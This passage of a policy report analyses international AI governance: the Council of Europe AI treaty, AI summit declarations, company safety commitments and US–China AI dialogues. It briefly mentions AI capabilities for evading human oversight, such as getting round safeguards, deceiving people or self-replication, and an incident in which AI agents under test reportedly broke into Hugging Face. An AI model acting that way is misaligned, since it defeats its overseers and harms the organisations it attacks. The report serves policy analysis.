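A shock isn't enough to produce a treaty either. In June 2017 malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused damage that the White House estimated at $10 billion. UN experts had failed to agree on a new report about cyber norms a few days earlier, and the attack didn't bring them back together. The United States and Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. There was never such a dispute about the cause of Chernobyl. When one side regards an incident as an attack by the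 other, both have a reason to distrust a treaty.

Wars have had a similar effect on the talks about autonomous weapons. Africanews reports growing alarm about the use of these weapons in Sudan, Ukraine and the Middle East. But governments also see from the fighting how useful the weapons are.

The 1991 coup attempt also made a treaty less attractive. The danger was so immediate that Bush preferred a pledge he could carry out at once. A shock shortens the time available, so it favours a treaty only if negotiators can finish one quickly.

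For AI, much would depend on the kind of shock. An accident that crossed borders and embarrassed the country where it began could lead to a duty to report such accidents. News that one country had begun to automate AI research would alarm its rival but could also give the leading country more reason to refuse a limit.

### Other explanations

An existing text clearly saves time once governments want a treaty. The experts who met in July 1986 drafted two conventions in four weeks, the second on emergency assistance, and the IAEA had already published guidelines on both subjects. But a text cannot make governments want a treaty, as the autonomous weapons talks show most clearly. Delegations arrived in Geneva with an agreed set of elements, a proposed timetable and majority support, and Russia still refused to "negotiate". Governments also had texts ready on forests and cyberspace, though these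 left the hardest disputes unresolved.

Whether a text becomes a treaty seems to depend more on how much a state must give up than on how narrow the rule is. The two treaties do impose narrow duties, since one mainly requires a warning and the other mainly requires exporters to respect a refusal. But some cyber norms are just as narrow, such as the ban on attacking computer emergency teams, which states have not made binding. The nuclear pledges of 1991 also concerned a few specific types of weapon, and they too stayed non-binding.

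Verifiability only partly explains which texts became treaties. Satellites can measure forest loss, yet there is no forest treaty. The Early Notification Convention is a treaty without inspectors, although a neighbour with a radiation detector can catch a state that fails to report an accident. Verification matters most when a rule would make states give up something useful, such as autonomy in weapons. Shoker and colleagues cite a French defence ethics committee that supported further research on such autonomy in 2021, partly to counter what enemies might develop. Inspectors would struggle to confirm that states were obeying a ban, because a software update could let a drone choose its own targets.

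Agreement among the strongest states comes closest to explaining which texts became treaties, but it also has exceptions. The United States signed the Rotterdam Convention but never ratified it, and the treaty has operated without it since 2004. In three other cases, powerful states agreed on content but no treaty followed: Washington and Moscow agreed on what to withdraw in 1991, the United States, Russia and China all accepted the cyber norms in 2015, and the United States and China both endorsed the first REAIM text. If "agreement" means that the strongest states also wanted a treaty, the explanation is nearly circular.

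A more useful question is what those states would have lost by being bound. Neither of the two successful treaties required a powerful state to give up much. States made the largest sacrifice in the table, withdrawing thousands of nuclear weapons, under pledges that stayed voluntary. A duty to report AI accidents, or to share measurements of research automation, would resemble the Early Notification Convention. None of the seven cases is a precedent for turning a declaration into a treaty obligation as demanding as stopping the largest AI training runs.

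## How did the OECD AI Principles lead to the Council of Europe's AI treaty?

Governments have already negotiated one treaty that draws on non-binding AI principles, although only the European Union has ratified it. The OECD adopted its principles in May 2019. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature. Its drafters took their definition of an AI system almost word for word from the OECD. The OECD's influence on the rest of the treaty is harder to trace, because the Council of Europe began working on AI before the OECD adopted its principles.

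### From principles to a treaty text

The OECD addressed its five principles to everyone who develops or runs AI systems, including companies. Under these principles, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, be transparent, and be robust, secure and safe, and those who develop or run it should be accountable for how it works. In June 2019 the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, India and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's text. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a history of the treaty that draws on interviews, counts 38 OECD members, ten other states and the EU as adherents to the OECD version.

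The Council of Europe held a conference on AI and human rights in February 2019, three months before the OECD adopted its principles. That September it set up a committee to study whether a treaty was feasible. The committee surveyed the existing soft law and concluded in December 2020 that a binding text would usefully complement it. A consultation in 2021 found broad support for this. Some respondents argued that voluntary self-regulation could replace binding rules, but governments went ahead with a treaty.

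A second committee took over in January 2022. The European Commission, which negotiated for all EU members, slowed the talks until their governments gave it a mandate that November. The Commission did not want the treaty to conflict with the EU's AI Act, which was still unfinished. Serious bargaining began in spring 2023 and took about a year. The Council of Europe's ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, and states began signing it in Vilnius on 5 September.

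### What the drafters copied

The committee's draft of July 2023 had its own definition of AI, which referred to algorithmic systems that use statistical or other mathematical techniques. In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition, and the committee adopted the new wording. The definition in the Council of Europe's treaty (2024) differs from the OECD's by little more than one verb.

| Part of the definition | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | Treaty, 2024 |
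|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | the same, plus "content" | the same, plus "content" |
| Effect on environments | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | "may influence physical or virtual environments" |
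| Differences between systems | "varying levels of autonomy" | "autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | "autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

The OECD added "content", which made clear that the definition covers systems that write text or produce images. The phrase "implicit objectives" covers systems that learn their goals from data, without anyone writing those goals down.

The treaty takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD, according to its explanatory report. Companies in the talks had asked for a definition that matched the OECD's to avoid conflicting rules, and the AI Act uses almost the same wording. Using the OECD's definition saved the negotiators from arguing over a new one, but that argument would not have been very difficult. The definition covers everything from spam filters to the most capable models, so a government could accept it without knowing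 what it would have to do about any of them.

The principles in the two documents are also similar, but this is weaker evidence of borrowing. Human rights, democracy and the rule of law have been the Council of Europe's main concerns since it was founded in 1949, so its lawyers did not need the OECD to suggest them.

| Subject | OECD principles | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | developers and operators should respect them | Article 4: each party must keep AI activities "consistent with obligations to protect human rights" |
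| Transparency | developers and operators should disclose enough for people to understand AI systems | Article 8: each party must ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" |
| Accountability | developers and operators should answer for the proper functioning of their systems | Article 9: each party must ensure "accountability and responsibility for adverse impacts" |
| Safety | systems should be "robust, secure and safe" throughout their lifecycle | Article 12: each party must take, "as appropriate, measures to promote the reliability" of systems |

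The treaty makes the OECD principles legally binding but only slightly more precise. It requires less on safety than the OECD recommends, because a government could comply with the treaty by promoting reliability where it thought appropriate and still leave unsafe systems on the market.

The OECD Principles are also easier to revise than the treaty. In May 2024, the same month ministers adopted the treaty, the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission an AI system that risks causing undue harm. The treaty has no equivalent provision, and an amendment to add one would take effect only after every party had accepted it.

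### What the treaty added

The OECD had already recommended that people should be able to challenge an AI system's output. Article 14 of the treaty requires governments to make a remedy available for human rights violations that result from AI, where international law already requires one. Governments must ensure that people have enough information to contest a decision and a way to complain to a competent authority. For example, if a public agency used AI to reject someone's benefit claim in violation of their rights, the claimant should be able to learn enough about the system to dispute the result.

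Article 16 requires each party to have measures for identifying, assessing and reducing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must apply throughout a system's life and, where appropriate, require testing before its first release and after major changes. The OECD had recommended continuous risk management, but the treaty makes governments legally responsible for requiring it. Hoxtell credits civil society groups with securing the impact assessments.

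Verification also became somewhat stricter. Each party must empower one or more independent bodies to oversee compliance at home. It must also report, within two years of joining, to a conference of the parties, a regular meeting of the governments that have joined. The conference can recommend interpretations of the treaty and help settle disputes, but it cannot inspect laboratories or overrule governments.

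Article 16 also contains the treaty's closest equivalent to a trigger condition. If a party considers a use of AI incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, it must assess whether a moratorium or ban is needed. The Council of Europe's summary calls such bans "red lines". But each government decides whether a use meets this condition, and if one does, the government only has to consider a moratorium or ban.

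### What governments gave up to get a binding text

The EU wanted the treaty to cover private companies unless a party opted out. The United States would accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies working on their behalf. President Biden could direct federal agencies by executive order, but Congress was still debating how to regulate AI companies. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position, which largely prevailed. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* likewise attributes the treaty's coverage of companies to the setting in which governments negotiated it.

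Article 3 requires every party to address the risks that private companies create, but each party can either apply the treaty's principles to those companies or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. Norway chose to apply the principles, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Hoxtell describes the result as an exemption for most of the private sector. That slightly overstates it, because parties must still address the risks, but a government could claim that its existing consumer law was "appropriate" and do little more. Private companies build nearly all of the most capable models, so this choice largely determines whether the treaty affects them.

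The United States wanted the treaty to cover national security uses of AI. American officials reasoned that governments that used AI for repression could then not join without changing their behaviour. The European Commission had no mandate to agree, because EU members had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act. The final text excludes national defence entirely and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities still respect international law.

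Another exclusion may matter more for AI research automation. The treaty does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Campaigners wanted it to cover early research, but officials feared that this would stifle innovation. A laboratory that used an unreleased model to design its successor might therefore fall outside the treaty. However, a model that the laboratory's staff rely on every day is arguably already available for use, and the text does not settle the point. Parties must still exchange information, as appropriate, about risks that arise in research, which could support a confidence-building measure but not a limit.

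The binding treaty also involved fewer major powers. China, India and Russia had endorsed the G20 principles but took no part in negotiating the treaty. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe did take part. Five of them were Latin American and none was African (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

Only Council of Europe members could vote, yet Hoxtell found that the United States and the European Commission dominated the talks. The Commission and many EU governments, including France and Germany, cared more about getting many countries to join than about strict requirements. They could accept a weaker treaty because the AI Act would bind them anyway. Companies also had little to fear from the treaty, and far fewer of their representatives attended the committee's meetings after the July 2023 draft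 appeared.

### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the treaty, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Five of the states are outside Europe: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The EU had ratified the treaty on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026), but no state had ratified it, and it was not in force.

The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so it counts only towards the five. It signed on behalf of its 27 states, none of which has signed separately. Unless some of them do, the three must come from the other 19 members, 15 of which have signed. The treaty would then enter into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the last necessary ratification came on 15 December 2026, for example, the treaty would start on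 1 April 2027.

The United States signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature, under Biden, but has not ratified it. Hoxtell considered ratification "highly unlikely" under President Trump, who rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. The EU had accepted weaker rules on companies partly to bring in the United States, which may not become a party.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, suggests two reasons for the delay. Governments have to take the treaty through parliaments and ministries, and some may be wary of a conference that would gradually develop shared expectations about how to apply it. The article also cites the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the treaty "expressive hard law", meaning it is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal. Signatories already have a duty not to defeat its object and purpose,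 but they can take credit for supporting it before they have to carry it out. Signing the treaty can therefore relieve public pressure much as a declaration does.

It is too early to conclude that this has happened. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention needed the same number of ratifications as the AI treaty and took more than two and a half years to enter into force, but it later attracted members beyond Europe. The Early Notification Convention entered into force in only a month, but governments wrote it just after the Chernobyl accident.

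### A stepping stone for general principles

The Council of Europe would probably have written an AI treaty without the OECD. It started work earlier, and it had already produced treaties on data protection and cybercrime. Hoxtell also reports that everyone knew from the start of the negotiations that the text would be binding. The OECD principles therefore did not have to win over reluctant governments, unlike the voluntary procedure on hazardous chemicals, which had won over exporting countries. They made a smaller contribution by giving the negotiators a ready definition and making the treaty easier to reconcile with other rules. This supports a modest form of the stepping-stone claim, for principles that required little of the governments accepting them.

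The treaty contains no capability threshold and no duty aimed at the most capable models. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that a model does so if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train it. The EU will carry out the treaty through this law, but other parties need not copy it. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions without a leading AI developer, including the EU, and found that only the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

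Parties could add a threshold later, since the preamble allows for further instruments. A protocol on research automation would have to set aside the treaty's exclusions for research and defence. It would also achieve little without the United States and China. Under Article 31, a country that did not help negotiate the treaty, such as China, can join only if every existing party consents, although Hoxtell describes the treaty as open to any state.

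The European Parliament approved the treaty by 455 votes to 101, according to Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. It has also called for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. Parliament evidently still wants stronger rules, but a separate agreement may be easier to negotiate than a protocol that reverses so much of the existing treaty.

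## What have the AI summit declarations committed governments to?

Governments held four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026, and none of the texts they issued requires a state to limit AI development. They came closest at Seoul in May 2024, when 27 countries and the EU said they planned to identify the thresholds at which an advanced model's risks would become severe. They wanted proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris, but neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi one sets or proposes a threshold. Sixteen AI companies promised more at Seoul than the governments did, agreeing not to build a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they chose themselves.

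### Who signed each text

| Text | Endorsed by | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | yes | yes | yes |
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | yes | no | yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | yes | no | yes |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, by a same-day count | no | yes | no |
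| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | yes | yes | yes |

At Bletchley Park in England, the United States and China both accepted that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) also lists India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, but not Russia. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

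The Seoul summit produced one text for leaders and another for ministers. China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join their agreement, according to MLex (2024), a regulatory news service. Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley text, are also missing from the list of countries that joined the ministers' agreement.

Different countries were missing from the Paris statement. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) lists 58 signatories, including China, France and India, but not the United States or the United Kingdom. The US government did not immediately explain why, though Vice President J. D. Vance had warned the summit against excessive regulation. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said the country would only sign initiatives "in the UK's national interest", as Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters. The British government later said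 that the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not address the harder questions about national security.

All three countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, as did Russia. Counts of endorsers vary slightly because some joined late. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives 88, the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) has 91. The United States endorsed the declaration without changing its policy. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, told the summit that the Trump administration rejected global governance of AI.

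### How close the texts come to a triggered agreement

The next table scores each text against the five parts of a triggered agreement and quotes the closest wording. "Weak" means the wording covers the right subject but nobody could act on it. "Partial" means officials could have developed it into a working part.

| Text | Trigger condition | Arbiter | Obligation | Verification | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
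| Bletchley | weak: "categorisations of risk" | none | weak: "as appropriate act" | weak: "tools for safety testing" | political: "we resolve" |
| Seoul Declaration and annex | none | weak: "supervisory bodies" | weak: "strive to promote cooperation" | weak: "sharing of information about models" | political: "shared intent" |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | partial: "identify thresholds" | weak: "credible external evaluations" | weak: "developing proposals for consideration" | weak: "safety testing guidelines" | political: "we plan" |
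| Paris | none | none | weak: "global dialogue" | none | political: a list of priorities |
| New Delhi | none | none | weak: "take note of" | weak: "benchmarks and best practices" | political: "voluntary and non-binding" |

Only one cell in the table has a rating better than "weak". None of the texts mentions AI research automation or specifies what a government must do if a model becomes dangerous.

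The Bletchley Declaration defines "frontier" AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models", which would be hard to use in a trigger condition because "today" is ambiguous. If it means November 2023, ordinary commercial models passed the threshold within a couple of years. If it means the day someone reads the text, the threshold rises with every new release and no model ever gets far beyond it.

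The annex to the Seoul Declaration is mostly about science. Leaders intended to make their testing methods more compatible, and said this "may include" exchanging evaluations, sharing information about models and monitoring safety incidents. States could turn these steps into confidence-building measures. Leaders also supported a network of AI safety institutes, which governments set up later that year.

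The Paris statement covers only civil uses of AI, according to Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025). Its priorities include access to AI, sustainability and avoiding market concentration. It mentions safety in a list of qualities that AI should have, alongside being open, inclusive and ethical. The cover note of the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) calls the decision to endorse the statement "Approval of an NBI", the EU's abbreviation for a non-binding instrument.

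Governments promised even less at New Delhi. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk" or "safety". In most sections, governments "take note of" or "recognise" a voluntary product of the summit, such as a charter on access to AI or a playbook on training workers. The section on security comes closest to the earlier concerns, but in it governments endorse "industry-led voluntary measures" and say that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important.

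### The Seoul promise on thresholds

The ministers at Seoul dealt with thresholds in four paragraphs, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) prints in full. In the first, they acknowledged their role in identifying thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI "would be severe without appropriate mitigations". The next two paragraphs name capabilities that could pose such risks:

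- helping non-state actors to develop, make, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons
- evading human oversight, for instance by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or replicating and adapting without human approval.

These are the most specific statements about dangerous capabilities in any of the summit texts. The second capability is the closest to AI research automation, since a system that adapts itself without approval is doing a kind of AI development. But the description would not cover a laboratory that automated most of its research with its managers' approval.

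In the statement's closing part, ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds and define the capabilities, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France, which was less than nine months away. The deadline was only an ambition, and it applied to proposals rather than to the thresholds themselves. A government that merely attended some discussions could therefore claim to have kept its word.

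The ministers also did not say that the thresholds would be common to all of them, so two governments could each have identified a different level of risk without contradicting the text. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release from the end of the summit, made the result sound firmer by announcing that nations would "work together on thresholds for severe AI risks" and that 27 of them had made a commitment.

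Even a finished threshold would not have required developers to stop. The ministers defined it as the point where risk would be severe *without* mitigations, so a developer whose model crossed it could continue after adding safeguards. They did not say who would decide whether the safeguards were good enough, or what would happen if they weren't. They also acknowledged a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of "commercially or publicly available" models, which excludes models that a laboratory uses only internally. The threshold paragraphs don't have this restriction, so officials could have written proposals that covered unreleased models.

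The OECD did hold a public consultation on risk thresholds in the summer of 2024, and governments published the first full International AI Safety Report just before the Paris summit. But the Paris text contains no proposals on thresholds and no new date for them. In it, governments noted the voluntary commitments made at the earlier summits and then addressed other subjects. The New Delhi text, a year later, did not mention the task.

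The governments did keep their easier promises to meet again, pay for the scientific report and connect their safety institutes. Those promises required money and staff time, whereas a threshold would have required governments to agree on a number or a test that might count against their own companies. The change of US administration three weeks before the Paris summit is also part of the explanation, since the US government had lost interest in the subject and most of the leading developers are American, while China had never joined the promise.

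### What sixteen companies promised at Seoul

The British and South Korean governments also announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit. Sixteen companies agreed to them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu.ai from China. Zhipu.ai accepted a stricter promise than the one the Chinese government had declined to join. In the leaders' declaration, governments only "note" these commitments.

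Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies. A framework has to work roughly as follows:

1. The company sets thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, with input from its home government "as appropriate".
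2. It assesses its models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training, and monitors how close they are to the thresholds.
3. If a model reaches a threshold, the company continues only if it judges that safeguards will keep the remaining risk below that level.
4. If no safeguards can do this, the company does not develop or deploy the model at all.

This has more of the parts of a triggered agreement than any of the government texts do, including a trigger condition and a demanding obligation in the last step. But the company itself writes the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, so a company that wanted to continue could set the threshold high or judge its safeguards generously. Verification is also weak. Companies must be open about how they carry out the commitments, but they can withhold sensitive commercial information and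 need only explain how outsiders take part, "if at all".

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, particularly welcomed the promise to halt models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

Ten of the original sixteen companies had published a framework by the end of the Paris summit, counting a draft from xAI: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, keeps a list of such frameworks. At the end of 2025 the list had twelve companies, these ten plus Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the original sixteen. It did not include the other six original companies, which are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu.ai. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024)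 shows that more organisations had joined the commitments by February 2025.

About 60% of the companies published a framework, which is the part of the promise that anyone can check. In late 2025 researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies had said at what level of capability they would pause development, although they had promised to, and Bengio had welcomed that part of the promise.

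The companies' promises to governments had become milder by the New Delhi summit, where they voluntarily committed to share insights into how people use AI and to strengthen testing of models in different languages.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Before the Seoul summit, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had already promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 to pause training if a model's capabilities outpaced the company's safeguards, until the safeguards caught up. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

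Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that promising to stop alone made little sense while rivals continued. The company also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that one firm could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards by itself.

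Another reason was that the tests were often inconclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic had applied stricter safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon, though it had not shown that the model could. A company can accept that uncertainty when it has to add security, but accepting it is much harder when the company has to stop.

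In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, which may tell outsiders more than the old policy did. It still makes a much narrower promise to delay development if it is well ahead of other developers and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. Anthropic itself judges whether both conditions are met. If every developer adopted the same rule, at most one would pause, and in a close race none would.

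Anthropic's rewritten policy probably didn't violate the wording of the Seoul commitments. Companies had reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed if they publicly explained why, which Anthropic did. It is more doubtful whether the policy fits the promise not to develop a model whose risks are too high. No government or other signatory had a procedure for objecting.

The policy led Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards in 2025, which a defender of voluntary promises could count as a temporary success. But this was the less demanding of the policy's two obligations. Anthropic dropped the more demanding one before it had ever publicly stopped a training run because of it, even though the company was among the developers most committed to such promises.

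Anthropic's main argument concerns stopping *alone*. A triggered agreement that covered every leading developer and included inspections would address that argument. A joint declaration without inspections would leave each government in much the same position as Anthropic. Unclear tests would remain a problem under any legal form.

### What governments have announced since New Delhi

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists AI's contribution to prosperity and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" as the two priorities. The second priority puts safety back on the agenda, at least in wording. The government hopes for "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches" that will outlast the meeting, according to the Swiss Federal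 Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Neither announcement mentions thresholds or a binding text. Swissinfo reports that the United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit.

In September 2026, ahead of the Geneva summit, leaders of about twenty other countries and the European Commission published "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on the margins of the UN General Assembly. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports 21 countries, while The Tribune's opinion article *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) reports 20 at the launch. The signatories cited a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They called for mandatory testing of the most capable models and for governments to report serious incidents to one another.

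They also asked the UN to consider a body that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. This is much closer to a triggered agreement than anything from the summits, because it includes a trigger condition, a possible arbiter and a role for verification. Crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting, as under the Vienna Document's rule on unusual military activities, and the leaders asked only that the UN consider the idea. Neither the United States nor China signed.

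On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France held a remote meeting of governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The companies promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French announcement set no timetable or penalties, so these promises depend on the companies' goodwill, like those made in Seoul and in September's White House accord. Britain plans to take up AI standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

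### Wider membership, or a forum kept alive?

Since Bletchley, the number of endorsers has roughly tripled while the content has become weaker, which suggests that governments gave up stronger content to gain more endorsers. The New Delhi declaration fits this reading well, because the United States, China, Russia and Iran can all accept a text in which governments "take note of" voluntary projects.

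The Paris text was weak on safety, yet the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it. The hosts' priorities partly explain the shift away from safety. Britain had called its meeting a safety summit, while France and India were more interested in investment and in spreading the benefits of AI beyond a few rich countries. Most of the additional signatories matter little for a triggered agreement because they have no laboratory near the frontier. The United States and China, which matter most, have never both endorsed a summit text that mentions thresholds. Both signed at Bletchley and New Delhi, but only the United States signed the Seoul text, which does mention them.

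More hopefully, the summits may keep a forum open until governments want more from it, as the Helsinki follow-up meetings did until Soviet policy changed. The series now has hosts until 2028, and the Swiss minister Albert Rosti wants "stable and effective processes" for international dialogue, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). However, the Helsinki meetings gave later negotiators written mandates. The AI summits have no permanent secretariat, and each host chooses its own theme. That is probably why the Seoul task could disappear without any government having to announce that it had failed.

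After the Hugging Face incident, some governments wanted more than the declarations offered, and they went to the UN and then to a video call with Macron. They had not necessarily given up on the summits, since the next one was still nine months away. Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore had all joined the threshold promise at Seoul, and all five signed the September call. Their ministers' earlier work may have made the idea of capability thresholds familiar, though the incident is the more obvious reason they signed.

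The texts alone give more support to the first reading. The summits do not seem to have displaced a treaty, since no group of major powers was trying to negotiate one on frontier AI. The Geneva summit will be a better test of whether the forum is useful. Without a treaty, the Swiss could still put the unfinished work from Seoul back on the agenda, name a group to do it, and set a date for its report.

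## What has followed from the 2024 US–China statement on nuclear launch decisions?

The United States and China have also discussed AI in presidential meetings outside the summits. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, the two governments had added a dialogue on AI and agreed on a channel to warn each other of incidents. The Trump administration says they also reached an understanding about human involvement in major military operations. None of this is legally binding, and neither government has published a text of the latest promise.

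### What Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies (APEC). They signed no joint text, and each government published its own account. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and agreed to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese account also included the point about nuclear weapons.

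The presidents had agreed to start talks on AI a year earlier, near San Francisco, and officials held one round in Geneva in May 2024. In July, China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. The Lima statement was therefore a rare agreement on a nuclear subject.

In a 2022 paper for a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France had already pledged to keep humans in control of and involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar statement. The military AI summit in Seoul that September adopted much the same language, but China did not endorse the text. Two months later Xi accepted a narrower statement, which covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information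 behind it.

This difference matters most for early warning. An AI system might analyze satellite and radar data, report that missiles are approaching, and rank three responses for a president who has ten minutes to choose. The president would still decide, so this would be consistent with the Lima sentence. The 2022 pledge would also require human involvement in judging whether the warning was real. But neither text defines how much involvement is enough. An officer who had 20 seconds to approve the system's assessment would be involved, though probably not in control.

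Neither text provides for verification. Satellites can count missile silos but cannot show how much a commander relies on software, and no government would let a rival inspect the computers in its nuclear command centres. Neither government had announced any plan to let a machine decide on a launch, so the promise probably required little change from either.

### The dialogue stops and restarts

The Geneva talks did not continue after Lima. The planned second round never reached the agenda after Trump returned to office in January 2025, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The two governments agreed to restart the dialogue only when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Trump said he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Neither side published a full agenda.

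Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted a protocol on best practices that would keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. As Fudan University points out, this moved the discussion away from direct military competition between the two countries. It also made agreement easier, because neither government had to limit its own use of AI.

Bessent said the Chinese were willing to talk because the United States was ahead. Shortly before the visit, he also described recent progress in one language model as a "step change". More powerful models therefore seem a better explanation for the restart than the Lima statement, which had led to no talks for eighteen months. The 2024 contacts may still have made a new dialogue easier to propose.

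### The September agreement in two versions

On 20 September Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York for talks on trade and AI. China's commerce ministry called the AI talks the countries' first dialogue on the subject under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments announced the results.

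The American column of the table below follows the White House fact sheet as reported in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese column draws on *Urgent* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, and on EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

| | American version | Chinese version |
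|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | by November | in November |
| Channel | for "SI incidents" | for AI-related incidents |

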